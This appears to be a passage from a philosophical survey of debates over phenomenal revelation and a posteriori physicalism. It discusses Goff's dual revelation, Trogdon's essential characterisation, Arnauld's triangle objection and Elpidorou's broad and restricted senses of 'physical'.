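In 2010 Goff called this idea the Thesis of Dubious Intelligibility: for some property, there are two conceptually distinct ways of knowing what it is for something to have it. He later admitted the name was rather uncharitable and changed it to "dual revelation". If the thesis is true of pain, a physicalist can accept even full revelation. The woman knows exactly what pain is by feeling it, the neurophysiologist knows exactly what it is by studying the brain, and neither can infer what the other knows. Nic Damnjanovic has defended a physicalism of this kind. Loar wrote of two independent "direct grasps" of a single essence, though it is disputed whether he meant that both reveal it.

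Goff doubts that people can know a property's nature in more than one unconnected way, though he does not deny that they can refer to it in many. He asks whether somebody could know what it is to be a bachelor in two conceptually distinct ways and, if not, why pain should be special. In 2015 he added the example of a sphere. Being spherical means having all the points on the surface at the same distance from the centre, and Goff sees no radically different way to say what a sphere is.

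Lewtas tries to prove that two concepts that both represent an experience completely and accurately must represent it in exactly the same way. Suppose that the experience has the essential properties A, B, C and D. Both concepts must represent A as it really is, and A has only one nature, so a concept that represented it differently would misrepresent it. The same goes for B, C and D. Lewtas concludes that anyone who had both concepts could tell that they refer to the same thing.

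Esa Díaz León replied to Goff's challenge about bachelors by pointing out that the property has more than one definition. One could say, for instance, that a bachelor is an unmarried man, or that he is a man who has no spouse. Geometry provides a better example. One can define a sphere by the equal distance of its points from the centre, or by an equation. With the centre at the origin and a radius of *a*, the equation is:

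x² + y² + z² = a²

These definitions are different, since a child can understand the one about distance without having heard of coordinates, and a programmer might use the equation every day without picturing a ball. Yet both specify the shape completely and accurately. This is a good objection to Lewtas, because it shows that two complete and accurate representations can differ.

But it does not answer Goff, because one can derive each definition from the other. The coordinates of a point say how far it lies from the origin along three perpendicular axes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the square of its distance from the origin is x² + y² + z², so saying that this distance is always *a* is the same as saying that the equation holds. Someone might not notice this, but she could work it out without an experiment. Similarly, anyone who knows what marriage and spouses are can work out that an unmarried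 man has no spouse. Neither example meets Goff's requirement that there be *no possibility* of deducing one account of the nature from the other. A posteriori physicalists say that pain and C-fibres do meet it.

However, these examples do not show that dual revelation is impossible either. Goff chose them because everybody agrees that we know the natures of these properties, but we know them by definition or by mathematics, where one would expect deductive connections. Physicalists can say that pain is special because people form phenomenal concepts by having experiences, not by learning definitions. Goff objects that Loar and Papineau explain only why the two kinds of concept are isolated, not how both could reveal the same nature. He seems right that this needs a separate explanation.

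Henry Taylor finds a more promising example in C. B. Martin and John Heil's view that every property is both a quality and a power to affect other things. Taylor argues that this view is plausible and fits dual revelation, since one could know what a property is by knowing either the quality or the power. If he is right, pain is not the only case of dual revelation. But identifying qualities with powers is controversial, and Goff regards it as an example of what is wrong with dual revelation.

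Goff mainly worries that dual revelation would allow people to believe in almost anything. He imagines that an old man comes out of a forest and tells him that a kindly spirit lives there. This is very weak evidence, and we would normally reject the spirit by Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not believe in more things than necessary. But suppose a believer identifies the spirit with the bark of the trees. The believer admits that nobody could deduce the spirit's kindness from the biology of bark, but says that we can know the same nature in two ways, as a kindly spirit and as bark. Ockham's razor then does not seem to apply, because the believer has added nothing to the world. In the same way, somebody could identify her guardian angel with her bedspread.

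Physicalists can reasonably reply that they identify pain with a brain state because the two occur together and seem to have the same effects, not just to avoid an extra entity. Bark, by contrast, does nothing one would expect of a kindly spirit. An identity claim needs evidence even when it adds nothing to the list of what exists. Goff would say that such evidence cannot make the identity intelligible. On his view, if pain and C-fibres were nevertheless identical, an omnipotent being who fully understood both would be surprised that she could not create one without the other. A physicalist who accepts dual revelation has to admit that this is strange, but it isn't obviously impossible.

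In his 2017 book *Consciousness and Fundamental Reality*, Goff calls the physicalist's proposal "Dual Carving" and answers it with a principle he names "Minimal Rationalism". Witmer (2020), in *Dual carving and minimal rationalism*, examines how the principle is supposed to rule out the proposal.

### How secure introspection is

Goff's case against opacity relies heavily on how absurd opacity sounds, which may not bother a determined physicalist. In *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism*, Goff therefore gives two further reasons to believe that people know the nature of their experiences.

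Goff gives two reasons to think that introspection reveals the natures of some experiences. The first is that people can be certain of having them. A man whose leg has just been cut off can attend to his agony and be certain that he feels like *that*. He cannot be equally certain that there is a laptop in front of him, since he might be living in a computer simulation. The second reason is that people know, without needing evidence, how some experiences resemble each other. Nobody can conceive of the experience of red being more like that of green than like that of orange. Goff thinks revelation explains both facts. If people know the natures of these experiences, we would expect them to be able to be certain of having them and to see which ones are alike.

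Goff argues that a posteriori physicalists can explain either of these facts, but not both. Papineau and Balog hold that a phenomenal concept can contain the experience it refers to, somewhat as quotation marks contain the word they are used to mention. The judgement "I feel like *this*" then cannot be false, because nobody could make it without having the feeling. But this does not explain how people know that red is like orange. Robert Schroer explains that by treating the concept of a shade of orange as a description of an experience composed of a red hue and a yellow hue. But the person still has to find out that her experience fits the description. Goff thinks that she would need a mechanism in her brain to detect this, and that she could not be certain because the mechanism could go wrong.

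A physicalist might try to explain both facts by partial revelation, saying that people know only the structure of their experiences, such as the two hues in orange, and that this leaves open whether the experience is physical. Goff replies with a dilemma. If the man in agony is in close contact with only one aspect of his agony, he can be certain only of that aspect, and not that he is in agony. If he is in close contact with all of it, it is hard to see why he knows the nature of only a part.

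The dilemma assumes that if we are certain something exists, we also know its nature, which seems doubtful. Descartes was certain that he existed before he had settled what he was. Goff says that he means certainty about pain in general, and that he does not need to claim to grasp every aspect of his pain.

In his 2017 book, Goff combines certainty and resemblance in one example. A gallery visitor looks at a painting with an orange splodge on the left and a red one on the right. She might be hallucinating the splodges, but she can hardly doubt that her experiences of them are alike. Goff thinks she is entitled to roughly as much confidence in this as in simple arithmetic, and calls such judgements "super-justified".

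Morris (2020), in *The Super Justification Argument for Phenomenal Transparency*, separates three kinds of judgement:

- I am having an experience now.
- I am having *that* kind of experience now.
- *That* experience resembles *that* one.

Morris accepts that judgements that merely report an experience, or point to its kind, may be super-justified, but thinks Papineau's account can explain this. Only judgements of resemblance would require revelation, and Morris doubts that they are generally so secure. Goff's own example is unusually simple, and it is much less obvious that attending to three seconds of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony reveals the complete nature of the experience. Someone may also drink the same wine for years before noticing that it tastes of cherry. A defender of revelation could say that her experience changed when she learned to taste the cherry, but this is hard to establish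 by introspection.

Miranda-Quiroga (2025), in *¿Puede la revelación servir de punto de apoyo al antifisicismo?*, questions even the judgements about kinds. On Goff's view, people and other animals are directly acquainted with their experiences, but only creatures that can form the right concepts know what the experiences are. To judge that an experience is a pain, one has to classify it. Miranda-Quiroga argues that Goff does not explain how being acquainted with a particular experience justifies a judgement about a general type, and that people can make errors or get confused when they classify it. He concludes that such judgements are about as fallible as ordinary perceptual ones.

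He adds that introspection seems to leave out facts that may be essential to experiences. For example, many philosophers think that properties have their causal powers essentially. If pain does, revelation implies that people in pain should know these powers, and they do not seem to. Goff can avoid this result by attributing the powers to hidden aspects of a larger property, but Miranda-Quiroga suspects that this is ad hoc.

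Goff admits that people make mistakes about their experiences and claims certainty only in some familiar cases, so the general fallibility of introspection is not enough to refute him. The question about classification is harder for him. "I feel like *this*" is very difficult to doubt, but it hardly classifies the feeling, and a physicalist can accept it. "This is a pain" and "these two experiences are alike" classify the experiences further, but are easier to get wrong. Goff needs judgements as secure as the one about *this* feeling that also reveal what the feeling is. His best candidates are simple resemblances, such as that between red and orange, but a person could know these without knowing the full nature of red and orange experiences.

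## Knowing part of an essence, or knowing it under another description

Goff assumes that if a phenomenal concept reveals a physical aspect of an experience, it must reveal that this aspect is physical. Kelly Trogdon, in *Revelation and Physicalism* (2017), denies this. He accepts that phenomenal concepts reveal something of the essence of experiences, but argues that experiences could still be physical. However, he thinks physicalists may then find it very difficult to explain how these concepts reveal an essence at all.

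### How concepts characterise things

Suppose a trucking company's employees form a picket line at its gates. It follows that there is a strike, and that there is one in virtue of what they are doing. People who have the concept of a strike are disposed to make this inference, and Trogdon takes the disposition to be part of what gives the concept its meaning. He says that a concept *characterises* a thing as having a property when dispositions to infer that it has the property are part of the concept's meaning. This assumes that a concept's meaning includes more than what the concept refers to, which some philosophers deny.

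The characterisation is essential if the property belongs to the thing's essence. Part of what makes something a strike is that employees behave in this way. Strikes may also be the most discussed topic in labour disputes, but a concept that characterised them only in that way would reveal nothing about what a strike is.

Trogdon needs Fine's account of essence here. Strictly speaking, the essential property is being such that, if employees behave in this way, there is a strike in virtue of that behavior. Everything, including Socrates, has this property necessarily, but it is not part of what it is to be Socrates.

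Trogdon's main example is phenomenal red, the phenomenal property of the experience someone has when looking at a red tomato. Part of the nature of phenomenal red is that anyone whose experience has this property feels a certain way. Trogdon writes "thus-and-so" for how the person feels, and leaves open whether this stands for a description or for a demonstrative such as "like *this*". He calls such a link to a particular feeling an experiential nature, or, more simply, a felt nature. The phenomenal concept of red characterises phenomenal red in terms of its felt nature, so it provides an essential characterisation, which is all Trogdon means by revelation.

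### The argument against physicalism

Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued from revelation against physicalism in 2001, as Goff did later. Trogdon reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. The phenomenal concept of red provides an essential characterisation of phenomenal red.
2. It does not characterise phenomenal red as physical or functional.
3. If it provides an essential characterisation of phenomenal red but does not characterise it as physical or functional, then phenomenal red is not a physical or functional property.
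4. Therefore, phenomenal red is not a physical or functional property.

Dualists and a posteriori physicalists agree about premise 2. Some physicalists, including Balog and McLaughlin, reject premise 1. Premise 3 seems plausible because, if phenomenal red is a physical property, being physical is part of what it is, and a person who grasps what it is could hardly fail to know that it is physical. Trogdon objects that premises 1 and 3 are not both plausible once we specify how much of the essence the concept captures and under what description.

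### Arnauld's triangle

A concept can capture one essential property of a thing without capturing them all. Trogdon accepts premise 1 because the phenomenal concept of red captures a felt nature, but this does not suggest that the concept captures everything essential to phenomenal red. Being physical may be part of the essence that it leaves out. If so, premise 1 is true and premise 3 is false.

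Trogdon notes that Antoine Arnauld made a similar objection to Descartes. Arnauld first made his name with his objections to the *Meditations* in 1641, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antoine Arnauld (1612—1694)*. Descartes had argued that he had a clear and distinct idea of himself as a thinking thing that is not extended in space, and of his body as an extended thing that does not think. Since God could create anything exactly as Descartes clearly and distinctly conceived it, he concluded that he could exist without his body and was therefore distinct from it.

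In the exchange published in English as Descartes's *Objections III and IV, and Replies*, Arnauld imagines a man who knows that a triangle inscribed in a semicircle has a right angle, but doubts Pythagoras' theorem. If the man reasons as Descartes does, he will say that he clearly and distinctly understands that the triangle is right-angled without understanding that the theorem holds for it. He will then reach the absurd conclusion that the theorem has nothing to do with the triangle's nature, and that God could create a right-angled triangle for which it is false. The man knows part of the triangle's nature, but mistakenly thinks that there is no more to it. Descartes could likewise be right that he is a thinking thing but wrong that he is not an extended one.

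Descartes replied that he had never claimed to know everything about his mind. He called knowledge "adequate" if it included every property of a thing, and he thought people could never be sure they had such knowledge unless God told them. His argument required only that he understand the mind as a "complete" thing, which meant knowing enough of its attributes to recognise it as a substance, something that can exist by itself. So Descartes did not base his dualism on a claim to know his whole nature, although Liu counts him among the early believers in revelation.

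He also pointed out that we can think about a right-angled triangle without thinking about the squares on its sides, but cannot clearly understand it as *lacking* the equality between them. By contrast, Descartes thought he could clearly understand a mind as lacking anything bodily. A dualist today can similarly insist that she isn't just overlooking the physical nature of phenomenal red, since she can conceive of phenomenal red without anything physical. This may be a good argument, but it is the conceivability argument, and premise 3 was supposed to be plausible without it.

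Another difference should worry physicalists more. Arnauld's man could prove the theorem from what he already knows about the triangle if he were better at geometry. But a posteriori physicalists believe that nobody, however good at reasoning, could deduce a fact about the brain from the phenomenal concept of red. The triangle example shows that a person can clearly grasp part of an essence and miss the rest, which casts doubt on premise 3. It does not show that one part can be as isolated from the rest as a posteriori physicalism requires.

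Goff would still not be satisfied, because he holds that every aspect of a physical property is itself physical. If phenomenal red is physical, then its felt nature, which the phenomenal concept captures, must be physical too. So a physicalist who says that the concept leaves the physical part out must also explain how it can capture something physical without characterising it as physical.

### Superman and Clark Kent

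Trogdon's explanation starts from the familiar point that someone can believe Superman can fly without believing Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. Similarly, a concept may characterise a thing in terms of a property under one description but not under another.

Suppose phenomenal red is a functional property, that of having some property or other that plays a certain causal role. Then being this functional property is essential to phenomenal red. We can describe this essential feature by mentioning the causes and effects that make up the role, but there may also be a description of the same feature that mentions no causes or effects. If the phenomenal concept of red includes only the second description, it captures the feature, yet nobody could tell from the concept that phenomenal red is functional.

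The same could be true of every other essential property of phenomenal red. Trogdon therefore thinks premise 3 can fail even if the concept captures the whole essence. He reads Elpidorou as granting that full revelation would be a problem for physicalists, but thinks physicalists need not concede this. His reply resembles Díaz León's answer to Goff but does not rely on assumptions about what people know.

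Premise 3 would be true if the concept captured each essential property under *every* description. But no human concept does that. Suppose the felt nature of phenomenal red is Bill's favourite property. Then "Bill's actual favourite property" is one way to refer to it, but nobody can learn Bill's tastes by experiencing red. Premise 1 is therefore false on this reading.

Premise 2 is true on all of these readings. The others do less well:

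| What the concept captures | Premise 1 | Premise 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the essence | Plausible | Fails |
| The whole essence, each property under at least one description | May be true | Fails |
| The whole essence, each property under every description | False | True |

By "fails" Trogdon means that there is no apparent reason to accept the premise, not that he has proved it false.

The table seems to leave out the view that most believers in revelation hold. They think that the concept provides a description of the essence that specifies what the property is, as "having a three-sided closed shape" specifies what it is to be triangular. They do not think that it provides every description of the essence. Trogdon's definition is much less demanding, because it allows any description that refers to the essential property in every possible world.

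A woman who has never seen colours could introduce a name for a phenomenal property by stipulating that Bill's actual favourite property is part of its essence. Suppose Bill's favourite property is part of the essence of phenomenal red, so that her concept refers to phenomenal red and characterises it in terms of something essential to it. By Trogdon's definition, she has an essential characterisation of phenomenal red, but she has no idea what it is like to see red. If having such a characterisation is enough for revelation, revelation is compatible with knowing nothing of interest about an experience.

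### Whether this is knowledge in Lewis's demanding sense

Lewis required much more. If the headache is in fact a firing of C-fibres, the woman who identifies its quale must be able to rule out the other candidates, which are the firing of D-fibres and the non-physical property.

Knowing part of the essence of pain is enough if, and only if, no other property could share that part, since Lewis's definition of essence requires only one property that pain must have and that nothing else could have. The felt nature seems to be such a part, but Trogdon's formulation of it does not make it unique. Socrates, too, is necessarily such that anyone with a phenomenally red experience feels a certain way, just as he is necessarily such that picketing employees make a strike. So, on a modal account of essence, this property does not distinguish phenomenal red from Socrates, let alone from phenomenal green.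 A better formulation is that phenomenal red is the property that makes people feel like *this*. Whether knowing that rules out the other candidate properties depends on what the person learns from "like *this*".

The case of Superman suggests that she may learn very little from it. A woman might know that Superman can fly but not that he is Clark Kent. Since "Superman" refers to Clark Kent, what she knows in a sense rules out that Clark Kent can't fly. But for all she can tell, Superman is somebody else in Clark Kent's office. She is in the same position as the householder in Lewis's burglar example.

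If a phenomenal concept is like the name "Superman", the woman with the headache knows of the firing of C-fibres that it is how she feels, but as far as she can tell, her pain could still be the firing of D-fibres or a non-physical property. Liu describes a physicalist who takes this position and can say that the woman knows a truth about the essence of her pain, but under a phenomenal description that only refers to the essence and does not capture it. Lewis would have no objection, because he had already granted people such *de re* knowledge when he rejected the Identification Thesis. Read this way, Trogdon's reply defends a thesis much weaker than the one Lewis thought incompatible with materialism.

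Alternatively, the phenomenal description might be one that only the firing of C-fibres could fit, however the world had turned out. Then the headache would rule out the D-fibres, even though the woman could not tell that it did. This would be revelation in Lewis's sense, and a physicalist who believed in it would be accepting what Goff calls dual revelation. Trogdon's argument allows for such a description but gives no reason to think there is one.

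Lewis himself could not have accepted this proposal. Stoljar explains that Lewis's two-dimensional account of necessary truths led Lewis to conclude that a posteriori physicalism is impossible. On this account, if two descriptions fit the same property in every world considered as actual, one could work out a priori that they do. The woman could then reason from how her pain feels to a conclusion about her C-fibres, which she cannot do.

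None of this rescues the three-premise argument, because Trogdon only has to show that premise 3 does not follow from revelation as he defines it. But a physicalist who wants to accept what Lewis denied still has to defend dual revelation, which Trogdon does not try to do. In the rest of his paper, he defines revelation in the weakest way his distinctions allow, as the claim that a phenomenal concept captures at least one essential property under at least one description.

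### The phenomenal concept strategy

Trogdon thinks that even this weak thesis can cause trouble for physicalists. Byrne reports in *Do Phenomenal Concepts Misrepresent* that since the 1990s it has been fairly orthodox for physicalists to concede that people have distinctive phenomenal concepts. Many physicalists use these concepts to answer dualists, an approach called the phenomenal concept strategy.

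On Trogdon's account of the strategy, physicalists begin by agreeing with dualists that zombies are conceivable, that Mary learns something when she leaves her room, that nobody can see how the physical facts explain what experiences are like, and that feelings seem distinct from brain states. They then try to explain all this by the peculiarities of phenomenal concepts, without supposing that phenomenal properties are peculiar. Finally, they have to explain why the concepts have these peculiarities, without assuming anything about experience that might conflict with physicalism.

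One peculiarity of phenomenal concepts could be that they capture an essence. Suppose a physicalist identifies phenomenal red with a property of the brain, and people protest that the two seem completely different. Trogdon suggests that this might be because the phenomenal concept captures part of the property's essence and the physical concept does not. He thinks physical concepts often don't capture essences. For example, people can have the concept of a neuron without being disposed to infer that a neuron has a cell body with a nucleus. By contrast, *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts* (Polcyn 2007) explains that on Loar's approach it is natural to suppose that we conceive of the property as it essentially is through both kinds of concept.

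If physicalists use Trogdon's suggestion, they also have to explain why phenomenal concepts capture essences. Some concepts don't, such as the everyday concept of water. Many mathematical concepts capture essences because mathematicians introduced them by definition, and Trogdon thinks something similar is true of the concept of a strike. But nobody introduced the phenomenal concept of red by defining it.

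A simple explanation is that phenomenal red has a felt nature and the phenomenal concept characterises it in terms of that nature. Trogdon thinks the strategy does not allow physicalists to say this. They promised to explain the puzzles about experience without attributing anything special to phenomenal properties, and a felt nature would be something special. For the same reason, they cannot say that people are acquainted with their experiences if they treat acquaintance as a basic relation with no further explanation.

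### Three attempts at an explanation

Physicalists could look for an explanation in the content of the concept. Perhaps the concept represents phenomenal red merely as "that property". This doesn't threaten physicalism, but Trogdon denies that a concept with so little content captures an essence. Janet Levin proposes that phenomenal concepts have richer content and describe a position in a space of similar qualities. The concept of phenomenal red might then represent it as more like *that* property (phenomenal orange) than like *that* one (phenomenal green). However, these are similarities in how experiences feel, so the proposal seems to bring felt natures back. It also describes phenomenal red only by its relations to other properties, but Trogdon agrees with Robert Schroer that the phenomenal concept conveys something about what phenomenal red is like on its own.

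Schroer's own view avoids that problem by treating phenomenal red as a compound. One component might be a certain degree of phenomenal warmth, which the concept of phenomenal red would represent. Trogdon replies that people can also form a phenomenal concept of that degree of warmth, and that this concept too captures part of an essence. But the degree of warmth does not seem to have components, so Schroer's account cannot explain how the concept of it captures part of an essence.

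A different approach explains what gives the concept its content. On Trogdon's theory of meaning, the concept characterises phenomenal red in terms of a feeling because people are disposed to make the relevant inferences. This is only half of what physicalists need, since it does not explain why the link to that feeling belongs to the essence of phenomenal red. Trogdon suspects that some facts about essences have no explanation. If someone asks why water boils in virtue of its molecules overcoming the attraction between them, rather than in virtue of something else, it seems appropriate to answer that this is just what boiling is. The same may be true of phenomenal warmth. Physicalists need not explain every essence, but this approach seems to require it.

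Finally, physicalists could appeal to what the concept is physically made of. Papineau and Balog hold that a phenomenal concept can contain the experience it refers to. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that the person grasps the experience's nature. If physicalism is true, every thought consists of neurons, including thoughts about neurons, and a person can think about neurons without knowing what is essential to them. Trogdon borrows Joseph Levine's diagnosis that a thing can be physically present in a thought without being present to the thinker's mind. Balog concedes that the structure of these concepts cannot by itself explain the kind of grasp they seem to provide.

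### How serious the challenge is

Trogdon does not claim to have shown that an explanation is impossible. He calls the challenge indirect because revelation would weaken what he regards as physicalism's best defence against dualist arguments, without refuting physicalism itself. Physicalists who deny revelation, or who explain the puzzles without it, do not face this challenge.

Physicalists also may not have to avoid all mention of felt natures. Trogdon has argued that an essential property can be physical even though the phenomenal concept does not characterise it as physical. If so, a felt nature may itself be physical, and a physicalist can consistently mention it in an explanation. Trogdon acknowledges that more permissive versions of the strategy allow this. But people will then ask why a property of the brain has that felt nature, which is the kind of question the strategy was supposed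 to answer.

The challenge also depends on what it takes to capture an essence. Trogdon dismisses the thin concept that picks out phenomenal red as "that property", but it seems essential to phenomenal red that it is that very property. On his weak definition, the thin concept therefore arguably does capture something essential, and physicalists should have no trouble explaining how people come to have such concepts. Trogdon could respond by requiring that a concept say something informative about what phenomenal red is. That would make it much harder for physicalists to explain why phenomenal concepts capture essences. But it would also strengthen premise 3, because physicalists would then need an informative non-physical description of the essence to answer the original argument, and Goff doubts that they can have one.

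## Fundamental and non-fundamental physical facts

Trogdon answers Goff by examining how concepts describe an essence, while Elpidorou examines the word "physical". Someone who leans on a table can feel that it is solid, and solidity is presumably a physical property, even though she does not feel the particles that make the table solid. Elpidorou thinks that people may similarly learn something physical about their pains without feeling the neurons or electrons involved.

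### Two senses of "physical"

Elpidorou calls a property physical in the restricted sense if physics posits it, as it does charge and spin. In the broad sense, a property is also physical if it supervenes on such properties, or if they realise or necessitate it. Trees, chairs and the Supreme Court are physical only in the broad sense. Trogdon restates the distinction in terms of what holds in virtue of what. An electron's charge is fundamental because the electron does not have it in virtue of anything more basic. A table's solidity is not fundamental, because the table is solid in virtue of what its particles are like and how they are arranged.

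Physicalists need the broad sense, because otherwise the existence of chairs would refute physicalism. Lewis's theory also allows for the broad sense. According to Stoljar, one of Lewis's two definitions of materialism is that every *fundamental* property in our world is physical. Someone who accepts this definition can believe in many properties that physicists never mention, provided that the fundamental properties determine which things have them.

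### Goff's argument with the two senses marked

Goff argued that if pain is physical, all of its aspects are physical, so anyone who learned part of what pain is by feeling it would learn that it has a physical aspect. One reply is that introspection presents aspects of a pain to people without their learning that the pain has them. Elpidorou rejects this reply because people do learn by introspection that pains can be intense and that espresso tastes bitter. He allows only that they need not learn everything at once. For example, someone deciding whether to take a painkiller may attend to whether the pain has eased without judging whether it is dull, even though it has been dull for an hour.

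A better suggestion is that a concept can reveal a physical aspect of something without revealing that the aspect is physical. Elpidorou's example is the concept of a jellyfish, which reveals that jellyfish have tentacles and soft bodies and move by pulsating. These features are physical, but the concept may not reveal that they are. A follower of Bishop Berkeley, who held that only minds and their ideas exist, could know that jellyfish have these features and still deny that jellyfish are made of matter.

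Goff could reply that these features are not essential to jellyfish, since an automaton or an unrelated sea creature could have them too. The concept would then be mildly opaque and would reveal no part of an essence. Elpidorou answers that Goff would have to show that *no* translucent concept behaves this way, but he does not pursue the point. Hearts may be a better example, because pumping blood is plausibly part of what it is to be a heart, and Berkeley's follower can know that hearts pump blood. But neither example is quite what an a posteriori physicalist needs. Someone who knew all the physical facts about an animal's chest could work out that something in it pumps blood, whereas a posteriori physicalists believe that nobody could work out how a pain feels from the physical facts.

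Elpidorou relies mainly on another reply, which grants Goff that the concept must reveal *that* the aspect is physical. With the two senses marked, Goff's argument becomes:

1. If the phenomenal concept of pain is translucent, it reveals some aspect of painfulness.
2. If painfulness is a physical property, every aspect of it is physical in either the restricted or the broad sense.
3. So if painfulness is physical and the concept is translucent, the concept reveals that painfulness has an aspect that is physical in one of these senses.
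4. The concept does not reveal that painfulness has an aspect that is physical in either sense.
5. So either painfulness is not physical or the concept is not translucent.

Elpidorou denies the fourth claim. He agrees that feeling a pain reveals nothing physical in the restricted sense. But it does reveal that the pain is dull, and dullness may be physical in the broad sense. Goff could avoid this objection by using "physical" in the restricted sense throughout. But the second claim would then be that every aspect of a physical property is one that physics posits, which would rule out most versions of physicalism from the start.

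In Elpidorou's own version, painfulness itself is physical in the restricted sense. This is odd, since no physicist posits painfulness, but his reply works equally well if painfulness is physical in the broad sense.

### What feeling a pain reveals

Elpidorou expects some opponents to insist that introspection reveals nothing physical, even in the broad sense. He thinks that simply asserting this assumes physicalism is false, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. A dualist will probably think Elpidorou assumes the opposite, since only someone who already believed physicalism would call the dullness of a pain physical. Elpidorou answers that Goff's claim is about what a posteriori physicalists can consistently believe, so to test it we have to suppose that their theory is true.

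This seems fair, but it makes Elpidorou's conclusion modest. A dualist can suppose that dullness is not physical and that people learn about it in exactly the same way. So on his account, feeling a pain supports neither side.

Another objection is that if introspection reveals that pain has a physical aspect, people who introspect should come to believe that it has one, and they usually don't. Elpidorou replies that introspection reveals that the pain is dull, which is a physical feature in the broad sense, but not that fundamental physical properties necessitate the dullness. He thinks the objection confuses the two, and that anyone who expects introspection to reveal the second is denying that the connection is a posteriori.

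Trogdon doubts that Elpidorou can use "reveal" in this way. On Trogdon's theory of meaning, a concept represents pain as having a broadly physical property only if people with the concept are disposed to infer that pain has some property that ultimately holds in virtue of fundamental physical ones. The phenomenal concept of pain does not dispose people to infer this. So Elpidorou must mean something else by "reveal", and Trogdon is not confident that there is a good alternative.

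This is a serious problem even for people who do not accept Trogdon's theory. To be physical in the broad sense is to be related in a certain way to fundamental physical properties. It is hard to see how introspection could reveal that dullness is physical in this sense without revealing that relation. If introspection did reveal it, someone could refute dualism just by introspecting on a headache, which seems implausible.

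Elpidorou would do better to say that introspection reveals dullness, which is physical, but does not reveal *that* it is physical. But this is the same as the reply about jellyfish. It does not depend on the two senses of "physical", since an identity theorist could equally say that introspection reveals the firing of C-fibres without revealing that it is physical.

The objection Elpidorou takes most seriously is that his view requires dual revelation, the idea that the woman with the headache and the neurophysiologist know the same nature in two unconnected ways. He concedes that physicalists have to defend this idea, and claims only that Goff has not shown that it is unintelligible for pain.

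The distinction between fundamental and non-fundamental properties may be more useful here than Elpidorou makes it. Suppose the firing of C-fibres necessitates dullness but is not identical to it. Then the neurophysiologist could know everything about what the firing is and still have something to learn about what dullness is. The two people would know the natures of different properties, so we would not have to say that they know one nature in two ways.

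### Why neurons stay hidden

Lewis said that discoveries in *neurophysiology* are not so easy, and physics does not posit neurons any more than it posits tables. The firing of a C-fibre is physical only in the broad sense. So if introspection reveals some broadly physical properties, we need to know why it reveals the dullness of a pain but not the branching of the nerve cells involved or the electrical signals between them. Elpidorou says that introspection makes nobody aware of neurons or subatomic particles, but his distinction explains at most why we are unaware of the particles.

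A person can feel that a wooden table is solid without feeling that the wood consists of cells, even though the cells are no more fundamental than the table. This is possible because being solid is distinct from having a cellular structure. A steel table, for example, is solid but has no cells. A physicalist could say that dullness is similarly distinct from the firing of neurons, and that introspection does not reveal the neurons because they underlie what it does reveal.

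An identity theorist cannot say this. If being painful just is being a firing of C-fibres, then the firing does not underlie the painfulness, because there is only one property. Elpidorou admits in a note that his reply works best for versions of physicalism based on realisation, necessitation or supervenience, and suggests that this may count against the identity theory if its supporters have no other answer to Goff. Lewis was an identity theorist, so he cannot use the reply. He denied that people know exactly what their qualia are, and it remains to be seen whether other physicalists can accept that they do.

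Somebody who knew what the particles in the table were like and how they were arranged could work out that the table would resist a push, which is why nobody finds it puzzling that solidity is physical. But a posteriori physicalists do not believe that anyone could work out in the same way that a pain will feel dull.

### Whether an essence includes what underlies it

Cortesi reports wide agreement that most versions of revelation are inconsistent with almost any coherent form of physicalism. But Lewis's argument looks much weaker once we distinguish a quale from its physical basis. Suppose that octopuses feel pain just as humans do, although their nervous systems are different. Then the firing of C-fibres and the firing of D-fibres are rival candidates for what realises the quale of the woman's headache, rather than for the quale itself. She could know exactly which quale she has without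 knowing which of her nerve fibres are firing, just as a cyclist can know exactly what it is for a lock to be unlocked without knowing whether it has slotted discs inside.

However, this works only if the same quale could have had a different basis. If pain could not occur without C-fibres firing, then the woman's C-fibres are firing in every possibility in which she is in pain. On Lewis's theory of knowledge, anyone who could rule out every possibility in which she is not in pain would then know that her C-fibres were firing. So how much people would learn from a headache depends partly on whether octopuses can have the same pains as humans.

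Stoljar also formulates the argument against physicalism without mentioning identity. In this version, one essential truth about pain is that some physical condition entails it. A woman in pain need not know this, so she need not know every essential truth about her pain.

Physicalists are committed to this essential truth if whatever is necessary to a thing belongs to its essence, because a condition that entails pain does so necessarily. On Fine's account, they are committed to it only if the entailment is part of the nature of pain. The connection could be one-sided, like that between Socrates and his set. Producing pain might be part of the nature of some brain state, even if being produced by that state is not part of the nature of pain. Lewis's Identification Thesis does not require knowledge of this truth, since it is enough to know *one* necessary and unique property of pain.

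Liu uses another of Fine's distinctions to make revelation less demanding. To be water is to consist of molecules with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, and Fine would call this the *immediate* essence of water. Hydrogen is the element with atomic number 1. Having that atomic number belongs to the immediate essence of hydrogen but only to the *mediate* essence of water, because one reaches it by asking what hydrogen is. A chemist could have known what water is without knowing about atomic numbers. Liu takes revelation to be about immediate essences alone, so it does not require a person in pain to know the nature of everything that a complete account of pain would mention.

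The distinction is of limited help to physicalists. It does not help identity theorists, because their theory makes being a firing of C-fibres the *immediate* essence of painfulness. Other physicalists could try to place neurons in the mediate essence of pain. But hydrogen is in the mediate essence of water because water's immediate essence involves hydrogen. If the immediate essence of a pain is just that it feels like *this*, it does not seem to involve anything whose nature would lead us to neurons. A physicalist who accepts revelation should therefore probably say that the physical basis of pain is not part of its essence, and must then explain what connects that basis to pain.

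### Functional essences

Realisation is the most familiar connection between fundamental and non-fundamental physical facts. A brain state usually realises a functional property, whose essence includes a causal role but not whatever plays that role.

If pain is a property of this kind, the woman with the headache can know what pain is without knowing any neurophysiology. But she would have to know the role, and if Liu's argument against functionalists is right, she does not learn enough of it from being in pain.

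So realisation physicalism may only replace a hidden neural essence with a hidden functional one. Its supporters could reply that the woman knows the functional essence under a phenomenal description, but they would then return to Trogdon's replies and the question of dual revelation.

### Grounding

Physicalists can also say that physical facts *ground* the facts about experience. Grounding is a non-causal kind of explanation, expressed by phrases such as "in virtue of". Grounding physicalists do not have to hold that pain is identical to a brain state or that its essence is functional. Their view allows pain's essence to be how it feels. According to Liu, there is also an argument from revelation against this view, though it is less straightforward than the one against the identity theory.

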